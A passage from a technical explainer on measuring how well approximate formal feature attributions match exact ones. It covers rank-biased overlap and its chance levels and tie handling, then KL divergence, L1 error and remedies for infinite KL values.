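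An RBO of 0.74 could thus describe the worst possible approximation of a five-feature attribution. Kendall's tau for the same two lists is −1.

### What a random order scores

Kendall's tau has a natural reference value of 0, its average for random orderings. Corsi and Urbano know of no such value for RBO and say that its absence makes scores and bounds hard to interpret. They call for research on it, particularly for finite rankings of the same items. In a student poster on the problem, Dragnev lists persistence, ranking length and the proportion of shared items as the factors to study.

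For complete attributions the value is easy to derive. Take any feature in the top $d$ of the exact ranking. Its chance of being in the top $d$ of a random order is $d/n$. The expected overlap of the two sets is therefore $d\cdot d/n$, and dividing by $d$ gives an expected agreement of $d/n$. Putting this into the extrapolated formula gives

$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{RBO}_{\mathrm{ext}}]=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n}p^{\,d-1}\frac{d}{n}+p^{\,n}=\frac{1-p^{\,n}}{n(1-p)}$$

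The result is the average depth at which the person in the model stops, divided by the number of features $n$, with any stop beyond the last feature counted as a stop at $n$. With five features and an average stopping depth of ten before this adjustment, the person usually reaches the end of the list, where any two orderings contain the same features.

| Number of features | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
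|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 784 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.013 |

The last row corresponds to an image of 28 by 28 pixels with one feature per pixel. At $p=0.9$, an RBO of 0.60 is the chance level for 12 features. It is six times the chance level for 100 features, and it is impossible for five, because even the reversed list scores higher. Scores from rankings of different lengths are therefore not comparable. An average over texts of 5 to 100 words would partly reflect how many short texts the sample contains.

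Given this, the example's score of 0.90 is less impressive. Of the 120 possible orders of five features, 21 score at least 0.90 at $p=0.9$, so a random order would do as well about one time in six. These 21 are the example's own order (B, A, C, D, E) and 20 of the 24 orders that start with A. Only five of the 120 orders reach the example's tau of 0.8.

*Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) describes a similar problem in weighted correlation coefficients. Giving more weight to the top breaks the symmetry between a ranking and its reverse, so the average score of random rankings is no longer 0. The paper proposes a function that moves this average back to 0. RBO is not a correlation coefficient, but it can be corrected simply by subtracting the expected score of a random order and dividing by 1 minus that expected score. Random orders then have an expected score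 of 0 at every length, although their scores still vary more in some settings than in others. The example's corrected scores still differ, at 0.45 for $p=0.9$ and 0.18 for $p=0.5$, because the lower persistence puts more weight on first place, where the approximation is wrong.

Another option is to adjust the persistence $p$ to the number of features. It would have to be about 0.987 for a random order of 784 features to have the same expected score as one of 100 features at $p=0.9$. The average stopping depth would then be 78, which makes little sense if users of the attribution look at only ten pixels.

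Recent work has also produced a relative of RBO. Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings*, present software for RBO and several related measures, among them rank-biased alignment. Moffat is one of RBO's inventors. Rank-biased alignment gives each shared item a weight that depends on the average of its two ranks, $r_S$ and $r_T$:

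$$\mathrm{RBA}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{i\in S\cap T}p^{\,(r_S(i)+r_T(i))/2}$$

For complete rankings, the upper bound adds $p^n$ so that identical lists score 1. It separates short attributions even less than RBO does. In a reversed list of five, every feature has an average rank of 3, and the upper bound at $p=0.9$ is 0.995. Swapping the top two features lowers it by only 0.0003.

### Three ways to treat ties

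The alphabetical tie-breaks used so far are arbitrary. Corsi and Urbano describe three alternatives, which differ in how they count a tied group that extends past depth $d$. In the exact ranking, C and D form such a group at depth 3 because they share ranks 3 and 4.

The w-variant, from the original paper on RBO, places both features at rank 3, so the top three has four members. The agreement is then twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two sets. This treats the tied features as truly equal.

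The a-variant corresponds to tau-a and averages over all ways of breaking the ties. At depth 3, C and D each count as half a member, because each comes first in half of the possible orders. A feature in a tied group that occupies ranks $t$ to $b$ counts as $(d-t+1)/(b-t+1)$ at depth $d$ inside the group. Multiplying each feature's counts in the two rankings and adding up the products gives the expected overlap, so the software doesn't have to go through every order.

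In the example, the a-variant gives agreements of 0, 0.75, 0.83, 1 and 1 at depths 1 to 5. The agreement at depth 2 is 0.75 because B counts fully in both rankings, while A counts fully in the exact ranking but only half in the approximate one, where it ties with C. The score at $p=0.9$ is 0.86. The four ways of breaking the ties give 0.900, 0.873, 0.855 and 0.828, and breaking them alphabetically again gives the highest score. At $p=0.5$ the average is 0.42.

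The b-variant corresponds to tau-b. It has the same expected overlap as the a-variant but divides it by a smaller number to allow for the information lost to ties. Its agreement at depth $d$ is

$$A_d^{b}=\frac{\sum_i c_S(i)\,c_T(i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_S(i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_T(i)^2}}$$

where $c_S(i)$ and $c_T(i)$ are the counts of feature $i$ in the two rankings. The b-variant is never lower than the a-variant.

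### How much the treatment matters

Corsi and Urbano tested the variants on 9,256 pairs of search rankings with ties from the TREC evaluation campaign. Breaking ties at random avoided the inflated scores that result from breaking them by document number, but it added noise. The choice of tie treatment changed scores by more than 0.01 in about 12% of the comparisons. It did so in about 70% of comparisons between simulated rankings of 10 to 100 items, where just over half of the items were tied on average. Attributions probably resemble the simulated rankings more closely, since the search rankings averaged 978 documents.

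Ties near the top had the largest effect. The many features with a score of 0 in formal feature attribution are therefore less of a problem for RBO than for tau, as long as enough other features rank above them. In the earlier case of 60 zeros and 40 features in random order, tau-b averaged 0.75. The a-variant of RBO averages about 0.24 at $p=0.9$, compared with 0.10 for a random order of all 100 features. Identifying the 40 relevant features therefore still raises RBO, but far less than it raises tau-b.

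Stopping the enumeration early also produces ties at the top of the ranking. In the five-feature example, A and B tie for first place after the first AXp, and the other three features tie for third.

| Compared with the exact FFA, p = 0.9 | w-variant | a-variant | b-variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact FFA itself | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Approximation after four AXps | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Approximation after one AXp | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
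| Any attribution with all features tied | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

In all three variants, as with tau-b, the score drops from the first AXp to the fourth. A tie between A and B is a smaller error at depth 1 than putting B ahead of A. The last row is more troubling, because the w-variant and the b-variant give an attribution that doesn't distinguish any of the features a slightly better score than the approximation after four AXps. The a-variant gives that attribution 0.82, exactly the expected score of a random order.

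### Which variant to use

In their first paper on ties, Corsi and Urbano recommended the w-variant when tied items are truly equal and the a-variant when their order is unknown. They suggested the b-variant when the score should also account for information lost to ties. They advised against breaking ties by an arbitrary rule or at random.

Later the same year, Corsi and Urbano withdrew their support for the b-variant and strongly discouraged its use. It gives a perfect score to two rankings that tie the same items, even though the true orders behind the ties may differ. It can also exceed the score from the most favourable way of breaking the ties. In one of their examples, the b-variant is 0.869, while no arrangement of the tied items gives more than 0.831. They extend the objection to tau-b. They still recommend averaging over all tie-breaks, which Moffat and colleagues also chose for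 their software.

This advice assumes that all the ties in a comparison have the same meaning. But the w-variant is better suited to the genuine ties in an exact attribution, and the a-variant to the temporary ties in an approximation. In the five-feature example, the a-variant has the smaller drawback: it scores the exact attribution 0.99 against itself instead of 1, whereas the w-variant scores an entirely tied attribution above one with real information. A researcher who uses the a-variant can report the exact attribution's score against itself as the highest score to expect from a perfect approximation.

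Corsi and Urbano also provide algorithms that find the lowest and highest RBO over all tie-breaks, and they recommend reporting this range when it is wide. In the example it runs from 0.83 to 0.90. They illustrate its use with a hypothetical developer who would replace a search system with a faster version for any query where the two result lists have an RBO of at least 0.99. Using the lower bound averaged over tie-breaks, 44 of 50 queries passed, but only 37 did in the worst case. Human judgements showed a change in result quality for just one query, so the worst case was far too pessimistic here. Corsi and Urbano acknowledge that such bounds can lead to overly cautious decisions and suggest that something like a confidence interval would be better.

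## What does KL divergence show that a ranking cannot?

Two approximations that put the features in the same order get the same Kendall's tau and the same rank-biased overlap (RBO), however much their scores differ. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, introduced in 1951, compares the sizes of the scores. Yu and colleagues used only L1 error, tau and RBO in their first paper on FFA, then added KL divergence in the follow-up to compare what they call feature distributions.

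Let $P$ be the exact distribution and $Q$ the approximate one, with $p_i$ and $q_i$ as the shares of feature $i$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Each feature contributes its exact share times the logarithm of the ratio of its exact share to its approximate share. In the five-feature example, stopping after four AXps leaves E with an approximate share of 0, which makes KL divergence infinite, so the calculation below uses a later stop, when only AD is missing.

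| Feature | Exact share | Approximate share | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.035 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.3 | 0.83 | −0.046 |
| C | 0.167 | 0.2 | 0.83 | −0.030 |
| D | 0.167 | 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.085 |
| E | 0.083 | 0.1 | 0.83 | −0.015 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.029 |

Features that the approximation overrates contribute negative amounts, so a single row does not measure the error in that feature, and only the total is meaningful.

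### Extra code length

KL divergence comes from information theory, where it measures how many extra bits per symbol a message needs, on average, when its code was designed for the wrong distribution. An efficient code gives short codewords to frequent symbols. Ideally, a symbol with probability $q$ gets $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. If the letters A to E are drawn at random according to the exact shares $P$, a code designed for $P$ needs an average of 2.19 bits per letter, and a code designed for $Q$ needs 2.23. The KL divergence is the difference, which is 0.042 bits when computed from the unrounded averages. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures* describes it as the "excess surprise" of someone who expects $Q$ when the letters come from $P$.

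The table gives 0.029 instead of 0.042 because it uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One nat is 1.44 bits. Both units are common, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes, so a published KL value should include its unit. All the values below are in nats.

### Shares of importance, not chances

A feature distribution has the form of a probability distribution, but its numbers are shares of importance. A's share of 1/3 does not mean that A had a one-in-three chance of causing the decision, so it is unclear whether the coding interpretation still applies. *Recommending Actionable Strategies* (2025) applies it to the relative importance of parameters and says that KL shows how inefficient it is to use $Q$ in place of $P$, but it is hard to say what a user of the attribution would be wasting.

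For FFA, one can construct a random draw whose probabilities match the features' shares. If we write the six AXps of the example as AB, AC, AD, AE, BC, BD and pick one of the 12 letters at random, the probability of picking A is 4/12, which is its share. A code designed for the approximation would need 26.8 bits to transmit the whole list, compared with 26.3 for a code designed for the exact shares. This gives KL divergence a literal meaning, but people don't compute attributions to compress lists of explanations. Normalised absolute Shapley values don't have a comparably natural random draw.

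Others have had the same difficulty applying information theory to shares. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) treats the shares of an attribution as a distribution and measures the explanation's complexity by that distribution's entropy, which is the average length of the ideal code. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls this measure convenient to compute but warns that it may not match how people think of complexity. Economists have similarly disputed the Theil index of inequality, which is the KL divergence between people's actual shares of total income and equal shares. Amartya Sen called its formula arbitrary and found little intuitive sense in it.

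The coding interpretation fits better in another common use of KL in interpretability research, where the distributions are a model's own output probabilities. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) sets one internal feature of a language model to zero and computes the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after. This measures the feature's effect on the output, so a high value means that the feature matters, whereas a high value in a comparison of two attributions means that the approximation is poor. A paper on attribution may report both kinds of KL, even though they measure unrelated things.

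### The range of values

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. StatLect's *Kullback-Leibler divergence* proves this with Jensen's inequality. The average of the ratios $q_i/p_i$, weighted by the exact shares $p_i$, equals the sum of the approximate shares $q_i$ over all features with a non-zero exact share, so it is at most 1. Because the logarithm is concave, the weighted average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of this average, which is at most 0. KL divergence is the negative of the average logarithm, so it is at least 0.

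KL has no general upper bound, but it rises slowly as a share shrinks. If the approximation cuts E's share from 1/12 to 0.01 and scales up the others in proportion, KL is 0.11. If it cuts E's share to one in a million, KL is only 0.86. For an approximate FFA that misses no relevant feature, KL is bounded. After $k$ AXps with an average size of $s$, the smallest non-zero share is at least $1/(ks)$, so KL cannot exceed $\ln(ks)$, which is 9.9 for 1,000 AXps of 20 features each.

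A single KL value is hard to judge because KL has no fixed maximum. It helps to compare the value with the KL of a uniform attribution, which gives every feature the same share and so contains no information about their importance. In the five-feature example, the uniform attribution has a KL of 0.092, so a KL of 0.029 is a moderate success. If five of 100 features shared almost all the importance equally, the uniform attribution would have a KL of about 3.0, and a KL of 0.092 would be excellent.

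KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense. It generally changes when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, and it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, with the two-feature distributions (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9), KL is 0.14 from the first to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third, but 0.51 from the first to the third.

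### The same order with different sizes

The table below compares four approximations with the exact shares of the five-feature example. The L1 error is the one for the normalised shares.

| Approximation | Shares of A to E | Tau-b | L1 error | KL(P‖Q) | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AD missing | 0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| A dominates | 0.90, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.955 | 0.707 |
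| E too low | 0.36, 0.27, 0.18, 0.18, 0.01 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.106 | 0.055 |
| All equal | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | undefined | 0.37 | 0.092 | 0.101 |

The approximation in which A dominates ranks the features in the same order as the exact scores, including the tie between C and D, so tau-b is 1, as is the w-variant of RBO. But a reader would conclude from it that the decision depends almost entirely on A, whose exact share is only a third. KL divergence is 0.955, more than 30 times its value for the approximation that lacks one AXp, even though that approximation has a lower tau-b.

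The opposite happens when two features are nearly equal. Suppose the exact shares are 0.30, 0.29, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.06, and an approximation swaps the first two. Tau falls to 0.8 and RBO at $p=0.9$ falls to 0.90, as they do whenever the top two of five features are swapped, but KL is only 0.0003. Swapping any two shares $a$ and $b$ gives a KL of $(a-b)\ln(a/b)$, which approaches zero as the shares get closer.

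Exchanging the last two features, with values 0.15 and 0.06, gives a much larger KL divergence of 0.082. Tau penalises both exchanges equally and RBO penalises the one at the top more, because neither takes into account the size of the gap between the exchanged values.

### Which errors cost most

KL is higher when an approximation underrates an important feature than when it overrates a minor one to the same degree. If an approximation reduces A's share from 1/3 to 1/12 and scales up the others in proportion, KL is 0.250. If it instead raises E's share from 1/12 to 1/3 and scales down the others, KL is 0.176. Both errors change the feature's share by a factor of four, and both have an L1 error of 0.5.

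The difference grows when the shares are further apart. If a group of features has half of the exact importance and the approximation gives it 1%, KL is 1.61. If the group has 1% and the approximation gives it half, KL is 0.64. As the 1% shrinks towards zero, the first value grows without limit, while the second never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Overrating a group raises KL only because the other features then receive too little importance, and here each of them loses about half of its share.

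KL divergence depends on the size of the feature as well as the size of the error. Dividing A's share by four gives a KL of 0.250, while dividing E's share by four gives 0.055, because KL weights each ratio by the exact share. But when A and E lose the same amount, KL is higher for E. If the approximation takes 1/16 of the total importance from A, KL is 0.009, compared with 0.055 if it takes that amount from E, which had only 1/12.

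Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, measured this asymmetry on maps that predict where people look in a picture. They started with a perfect map and set a random quarter of its above-average pixels to zero. Correlation with the true map fell only from 1 to 0.85, but KL rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 for a map that gives every pixel the same value. A map based on one person's gaze had a KL of 6.19, even though its correlation with where the others looked was 0.53. The KL values depend partly on the tiny constant that kept them finite, but KL typically rates flat maps better than incomplete ones.

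The five-feature example shows the same pattern. The approximation with E too low keeps all the features in order and preserves the exact ratios among the other four, yet its KL(P‖Q) is higher than that of five equal shares (0.106 against 0.092). In the reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), it is clearly better than equal shares (0.055 against 0.101). This direction weights each log ratio by the approximate share, so a feature that the approximation almost leaves out adds little to the total.

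The choice of direction can therefore change which approximation scores better. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025), which traces a language model's answers to parts of its context, finds no principled reason to prefer either direction for that task. When one of the two attributions is exact, the case for putting it first is stronger, and *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) does this when it describes KL as a measure of approximation error. With the exact attribution as P, KL(P‖Q) shows how badly the approximation Q underrates the features that matter. KL(Q‖P) is more useful to someone who is more worried about features the approximation overrates.

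### KL divergence or L1 error

KL is useful as a penalty on ratios, even without the coding interpretation. Reducing E's share from 1/12 to 0.01 moves only 7% of the total importance, so the L1 error is low, but E has almost disappeared from the explanation. KL gives more weight to such a loss than L1 does.

KL can also separate errors between groups of features from errors within them, because it obeys a chain rule. For the approximation with only AD missing, we can put A and B in one group and C, D and E in another. The groups' exact shares are 58% and 42%, and their approximate shares are 60% and 40%. This difference contributes only 0.0006 of the total KL of 0.029. Errors within the first group contribute 0.006, and errors within the second contribute 0.023. The approximation therefore divides importance between the groups almost correctly, and most of its error is in how it divides importance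 among C, D and E. For an image, the groups could be regions and the features could be pixels.

The main argument for L1 error is that it is easy to interpret. Half of the L1 error between two distributions is the share of importance that the approximation assigns to the wrong features, which is 10% when only AD is missing. L1 error is the same in both directions and never exceeds 2. *A new class of α-transformations for the spatial analysis of Compositional Data* (2021), which predicts sets of shares, uses the halved error, called total variation distance, and mentions KL only as an alternative. L1 error is also much lower for the approximation with E too low than for the one with equal shares, which seems right for most purposes. Bylinskii and colleagues cite a study in which KL was among the measures that agreed least with people's judgements of how similar saliency maps were, but they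 caution that visual judgements overlook small values, which can matter in a probabilistic map.

L1 error also obeys the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not. This is useful when the exact attribution is impractical to compute. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, Yu and colleagues had to use the approximate FFA after two hours as the reference for shorter runs. A shorter run's L1 error against the exact FFA is at most its error against the two-hour result plus the two-hour result's error against the exact FFA.

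A low KL guarantees a low L1 error, because KL is always at least half the square of the L1 error between the same distributions. If KL is 0.005, for example, the L1 error is at most 0.1. However, KL can be very high even when the L1 error is tiny, if the approximation assigns almost no importance to a feature with a small exact share. L1 error is therefore the better default for comparing shares of importance, and KL is more useful as a second figure that shows when a feature is severely underrated.

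## Why does one zero-probability feature make KL divergence infinite, and what can be done about it?

Each feature adds a term $p_i\ln(p_i/q_i)$ to KL divergence. If the exact share $p_i$ is positive and the approximate share $q_i$ is zero, that term is infinite, which makes the total infinite. This happens often with FFA, because an enumeration that stops early may miss features that matter. A single infinite value also makes the average over many decisions infinite, so researchers have to deal with it, and the method they choose can change which approximation looks better.

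### The four cases

| Exact share | Approximate share | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | $p\ln(p/q)$ | finite, and negative if the feature is overrated |
| zero | positive | 0 | $p$ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows |
| zero | zero | 0 | convention |
| positive | zero | infinite | the ratio $p/q$ has no upper limit as $q$ approaches 0 |

SciPy has a function that computes a single term by the same rules. In the five-feature example, the last case applies to E after four AXps. The other features cannot offset E's infinite term, because each term is at least $p-q$ and the negative terms therefore sum to at least −1. In the reverse direction, E contributes 0 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.146 nats.

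Only an exact zero makes KL divergence infinite. The smallest positive number that double precision can store is about $5\times10^{-324}$. A feature with an exact share of 0.00005 and an approximate share that small would add only 0.037 to KL.

### Why stopping early produces zeros

A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp. As Yu and colleagues point out, a feature's FFA is above zero exactly when it is relevant. KL(P‖Q) therefore stays infinite until the enumeration has found at least one AXp for every relevant feature. KL(Q‖P) is always finite, because every AXp on a partial list is genuine and so contains only relevant features.

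KL depends more on which AXps are on the list than on how many. Suppose an enumeration of the example finds five of the six AXps, missing only AE. Its L1 error on the normalised shares is 0.23, but its KL is infinite. Another run stops after AE, BC and BD. Its L1 error is higher, at 0.33, but these three AXps cover all five features, so its KL is finite, at 0.10.

Sampled Shapley values can have the opposite problem. In the two-feature model from the first section, the exact Shapley values are 0 and 1/4. Sampling might give 0.01 and 0.24, which become shares of 4% and 96%. KL(P‖Q) is then 0.04, but KL(Q‖P) is infinite because the first feature's estimated share is nonzero while its exact share is zero.

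A simple model shows how long a rare feature can stay hidden. If someone draws AXps uniformly at random, with repetition, a feature with an FFA of $a$ is still missing after $k$ draws with probability

$$(1-a)^k$$

A feature with an FFA of 0.001 has a 37% chance of still being missing after 1,000 draws and a 5% chance after 3,000. If a decision has 20 such features, on average one is still missing after 3,000 draws. The missing feature adds only 0.001 to the L1 error of the raw scores, but it makes KL infinite.

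An enumeration never returns the same AXp twice, which helps a little. If there are 10,000 AXps and the feature is in ten of them, the chance that it is missing after 3,000 random AXps is 2.8%, compared with 5% if repeats were allowed. But a feature that occurs in only one AXp can still be missing near the end of the enumeration. With ten such features, each in a different AXp, there is a 65% chance that at least one is missing after 90% of the AXps have been found.

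Real enumerations also don't draw AXps at random. In one basic step, the algorithm starts from a minimal set of features that includes at least one feature from every AXp found so far. If changing the features in this set cannot alter the decision, the remaining features guarantee it, so they must contain a new AXp. The algorithm extracts that AXp by trying to remove each remaining feature in turn and keeping those needed to guarantee the decision.

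After AB, BC, BD and AC, one such set is {B, C}. Changing B and C cannot alter the decision, so {A, D, E} contains a new AXp, the fifth. To find it, the algorithm tries to remove features from {A, D, E} in an arbitrary order. If it tries D before E, it ends up with AE, and KL falls from infinity to 0.029. If it tries E first, it ends up with AD, and KL stays infinite.

Yu and colleagues stress that a good early approximation needs diverse AXps, and report that this step produces them. Searching for AXps directly tends to give less varied ones at first. Diversity helps keep KL finite because similar AXps cover the same features and can leave others with zero probability.

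### Telling a true zero from a false one

It is hard to know whether a zero is genuine without the exact attribution. Yu and colleagues show that deciding whether a feature's FFA exceeds a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether the feature is relevant. For classifiers written as a list of alternative conditions, this problem is hard for the complexity class $\Sigma_2^P$, which computer scientists believe is larger than NP.

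Contrastive explanations can sometimes expose a false zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) builds on the duality between AXps and contrastive explanations, which implies that the same features occur in both kinds. Each feature is in a contrastive explanation because some AXp contains it and none of the explanation's other features. In the example, E belongs to the contrastive explanation {B, C, D, E}, so anyone who finds that set knows that E is relevant, even before finding AE.

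An enumeration that builds contrastive explanations from the AXps it already has, as in the step above, cannot give this warning, because those explanations contain only features it has already found. One that searches for AXps directly and extracts contrastive explanations along the way can give the warning, since these explanations can include new features. The warning shows that the feature's score should be above zero but not what the score should be.

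### When infinity is the right answer

*Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, a thesis on estimating word probabilities, calls an infinite KL sensible when both distributions are known exactly. A single outcome can then settle which one is true. QuantEcon calls such an outcome a "smoking gun". In the random draw of letters from the list of AXps, the letter E would be a smoking gun, because letters that include E cannot have come from the approximate distribution. A code designed for that distribution might have no codeword for E, so no finite number of extra bits would be enough to encode it.

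The thesis also explains that the infinity can be an artefact of estimating a distribution from limited data and wrongly setting a probability to zero. This is common with language. Lee's *Measures of Distributional Similarity* cites a study that split a million words of text into 75% for training and 25% for testing. The training part lacked 12% of the pairs of neighbouring words found in the test part, though these pairs were obviously possible.

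An early-stopped FFA resembles the language case, because the zero for E means only that the enumeration has not yet found AE. Ben-Gurion University's *Computing KL Divergence*, a course note, advises never treating an event as impossible when the probabilities come from counts. That advice is too strict for FFA, because an irrelevant feature appears in no AXp and so has a score of zero even after full enumeration.

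Whether infinity is appropriate also depends on how people use the attribution. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's decision depends on the applicant's sex. A false zero would wrongly clear the lender, which is a different kind of error from a score that is somewhat too low. An infinite KL correctly flags this error, but a list of the missed features would be more useful, because infinity doesn't show which features are missing, how many there are or how important they are. If the aim is to track how an approximation improves over time, infinity is an artefact that hides all progress until every relevant feature has a nonzero score.

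### Dropping the zero

Leaving out the infinite term is the simplest remedy, but the result is not a KL divergence. In the example, the remaining terms add up to −0.025, and KL cannot be negative. The sum can fall below zero because the exact shares without E add up to 11/12 instead of 1, so the proof that KL is at least zero no longer applies.

Dropping terms also makes an approximation look better when it misses more features. After the first AXp, C, D and E are missing, and the remaining terms add up to −0.31, which looks better than −0.025. Rescaling the exact shares of the remaining features makes the result a proper divergence, but it still covers only the features that the approximation has found, so missing features can still lower it. It is 0.060 after four AXps but 0.010 after one, because A and B have nearly equal exact shares and the first AXp gives them equal scores.

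### Adding a constant

Smoothing gives every feature a small positive share. The usual method adds a constant $c$ to each approximate share and divides by the new total. After four AXps, the example's KL is 0.16 for a constant of 0.01, 0.34 for 0.001 and 0.92 for 0.000001. Each further factor of ten adds about 0.19. For small constants,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx-0.232+\tfrac{1}{12}\ln\tfrac{1}{c}$$

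The factor 1/12 is the missing feature's exact share. KL grows without limit as the constant shrinks, so no value of the constant is a natural choice.

The constant can change which of two approximations has the lower KL divergence, even though the attributions stay the same. In the previous section, the approximation in which A dominates had a KL divergence of 0.955. The approximation after four AXps has a lower one, 0.92, with a constant of 0.000001, but a higher one, 1.11, with a constant ten times smaller.

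The same constant can give different results depending on where it enters the calculation. Adding 0.01 to the raw FFA scores gives 0.21, while adding it to the shares gives 0.16, because the raw scores sum to 2, which halves the constant's effect. Software can hide the rescaling step. SciPy's entropy function accepts raw FFA scores without a warning because it rescales both inputs before computing KL.

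Large constants distort the KL divergence when most features are irrelevant. Suppose 50 of an image's 784 pixels share all the importance equally. Adding 0.001 to every pixel adds 0.784 in total, most of it to irrelevant pixels, and a perfect approximation would then have a KL of 0.53 instead of 0. Absolute discounting, described in a note from Ben-Gurion University, avoids this. It gives a small constant only to items that occur in one distribution but not the other, and subtracts the amount added in equal parts from the distribution's other items. Irrelevant pixels keep their zeros, and a perfect approximation scores 0. The choice of constant is still arbitrary, though. The note's example value of 0.0001 gives a KL of 0.54 for the approximation after four AXps.

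We can also use the data to estimate how much probability to set aside for missing features. The Good-Turing method, which *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* describes for rare word pairs, estimates the total probability of unseen items by dividing the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations. The four AXps contain eight letters in total, and only D occurs once, so the estimate for everything unseen is 1/8, not far from E's true share of 1/12. Giving E this share and scaling down the others yields a KL divergence of 0.064.

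That result is more reasonable than the others, but partly by luck. The method assumes random draws, and an enumeration isn't random. E is also the only missing feature in the example. In an image with hundreds of zeros, the estimate would not show which pixels were relevant.

### Comparing with a mixture

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids zeros by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, $M=(P+Q)/2$:

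$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Any feature with a positive share in $P$ or $Q$ also has one in $M$, so the result is always finite. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ doesn't change the result, which never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the example it is 0.044.

A missing feature with an exact share of $z$ adds $\tfrac{z}{2}\ln 2$, or about $0.35z$, to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For E, this is 0.029 of the total of 0.044. A feature with a share of 0.00005 adds almost nothing, so the divergence barely changes when a small feature disappears. Detecting such losses was the main reason to report KL next to L1 error. Another advantage of Jensen-Shannon divergence over KL, as QuantEcon notes, is that its square root obeys the triangle inequality, as L1 error does.

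Skew divergence keeps more of KL's character. Lee introduced it for sparse word counts, where KL is often undefined. It mixes a little of the exact distribution into the approximate one:

$$s_\alpha=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P\,\|\,\alpha Q+(1-\alpha)P\bigr)$$

With $\alpha=0.99$, the value Lee used, the example gives 0.36. A missing feature now counts as if the approximation had given it 1% of its exact share, which is easier to interpret than an added constant because the percentage is the same for every missing feature. Features that have zero share in both attributions stay at zero, and a perfect approximation scores exactly 0. The measure cannot exceed $\ln 100$, or about 4.6.

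The choice of $\alpha$ still matters, since 0.9 gives 0.16 and 0.999 gives 0.55. Lee's evidence for 0.99 comes from a different task. She used several measures to find nouns that occur with similar verbs, then used those nouns to guess which of two verbs had occurred with a given noun in newswire text. Skew divergence led to the fewest errors. Her later paper, *On the Effectiveness of the Skew Divergence for Statistical Language Analysis* (2001), found that skew divergence beat KL even when KL used more sophisticated probability estimates. According to *Quantum Skew Divergence* (2013), the mixing was meant to shift the focus to events that occur in both distributions. This helps when searching for similar words, but it is not obviously an advantage when checking for missing features.

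The table below applies the main remedies to five approximations of the example.

| Approximation | KL(P‖Q) | Constant of 0.001 | Jensen-Shannon | Skew, α = 0.99 | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one AXp | infinite | 1.77 | 0.174 | 1.61 | 0.549 |
| After four AXps | infinite | 0.34 | 0.044 | 0.36 | 0.146 |
| Only AE missing | infinite | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| Only AD missing | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
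| All features equal | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.101 |

All the remedies separate the three approximations for which KL(P‖Q) is infinite, and rank them in the same order. They disagree about how five equal shares compare with these approximations. Only the reverse direction, KL(Q‖P), rates the approximation that lacks AE as better than equal shares, and only slightly. L1 error agrees by a wider margin, at 0.23 against 0.37. The other remedies still rate losing E as worse than not distinguishing the features at all. Someone who wants a finite number without adding a constant can use KL(Q‖P) for early-stopped FFA, but it reveals little about small missing features.

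### Replacing infinity by 0.5

Yu and colleagues averaged KL divergence over 75 decisions in their tests of approximate FFA, counting every infinite value as 0.5. They chose 0.5 because no finite value in their experiments exceeded it.

The rule has some merits. It is simple, they disclosed it, and an approximation that misses a relevant feature never gets a better score than one that misses none. But the averages are hard to interpret. If $f$ is the share of decisions with an infinite KL and $m$ is the mean KL of the others, the reported mean is

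$$0.5f+(1-f)m$$

This mean combines how often the approximation misses a relevant feature with how well it distributes importance when it misses none. A reported mean of 0.18 could come from 75 finite values, from 15 infinite values and 60 finite ones that average 0.10, or from 27 infinite values and 48 perfect approximations. A curve of this mean over time can fall because the enumeration has found missing features, because the finite values have decreased, or both.

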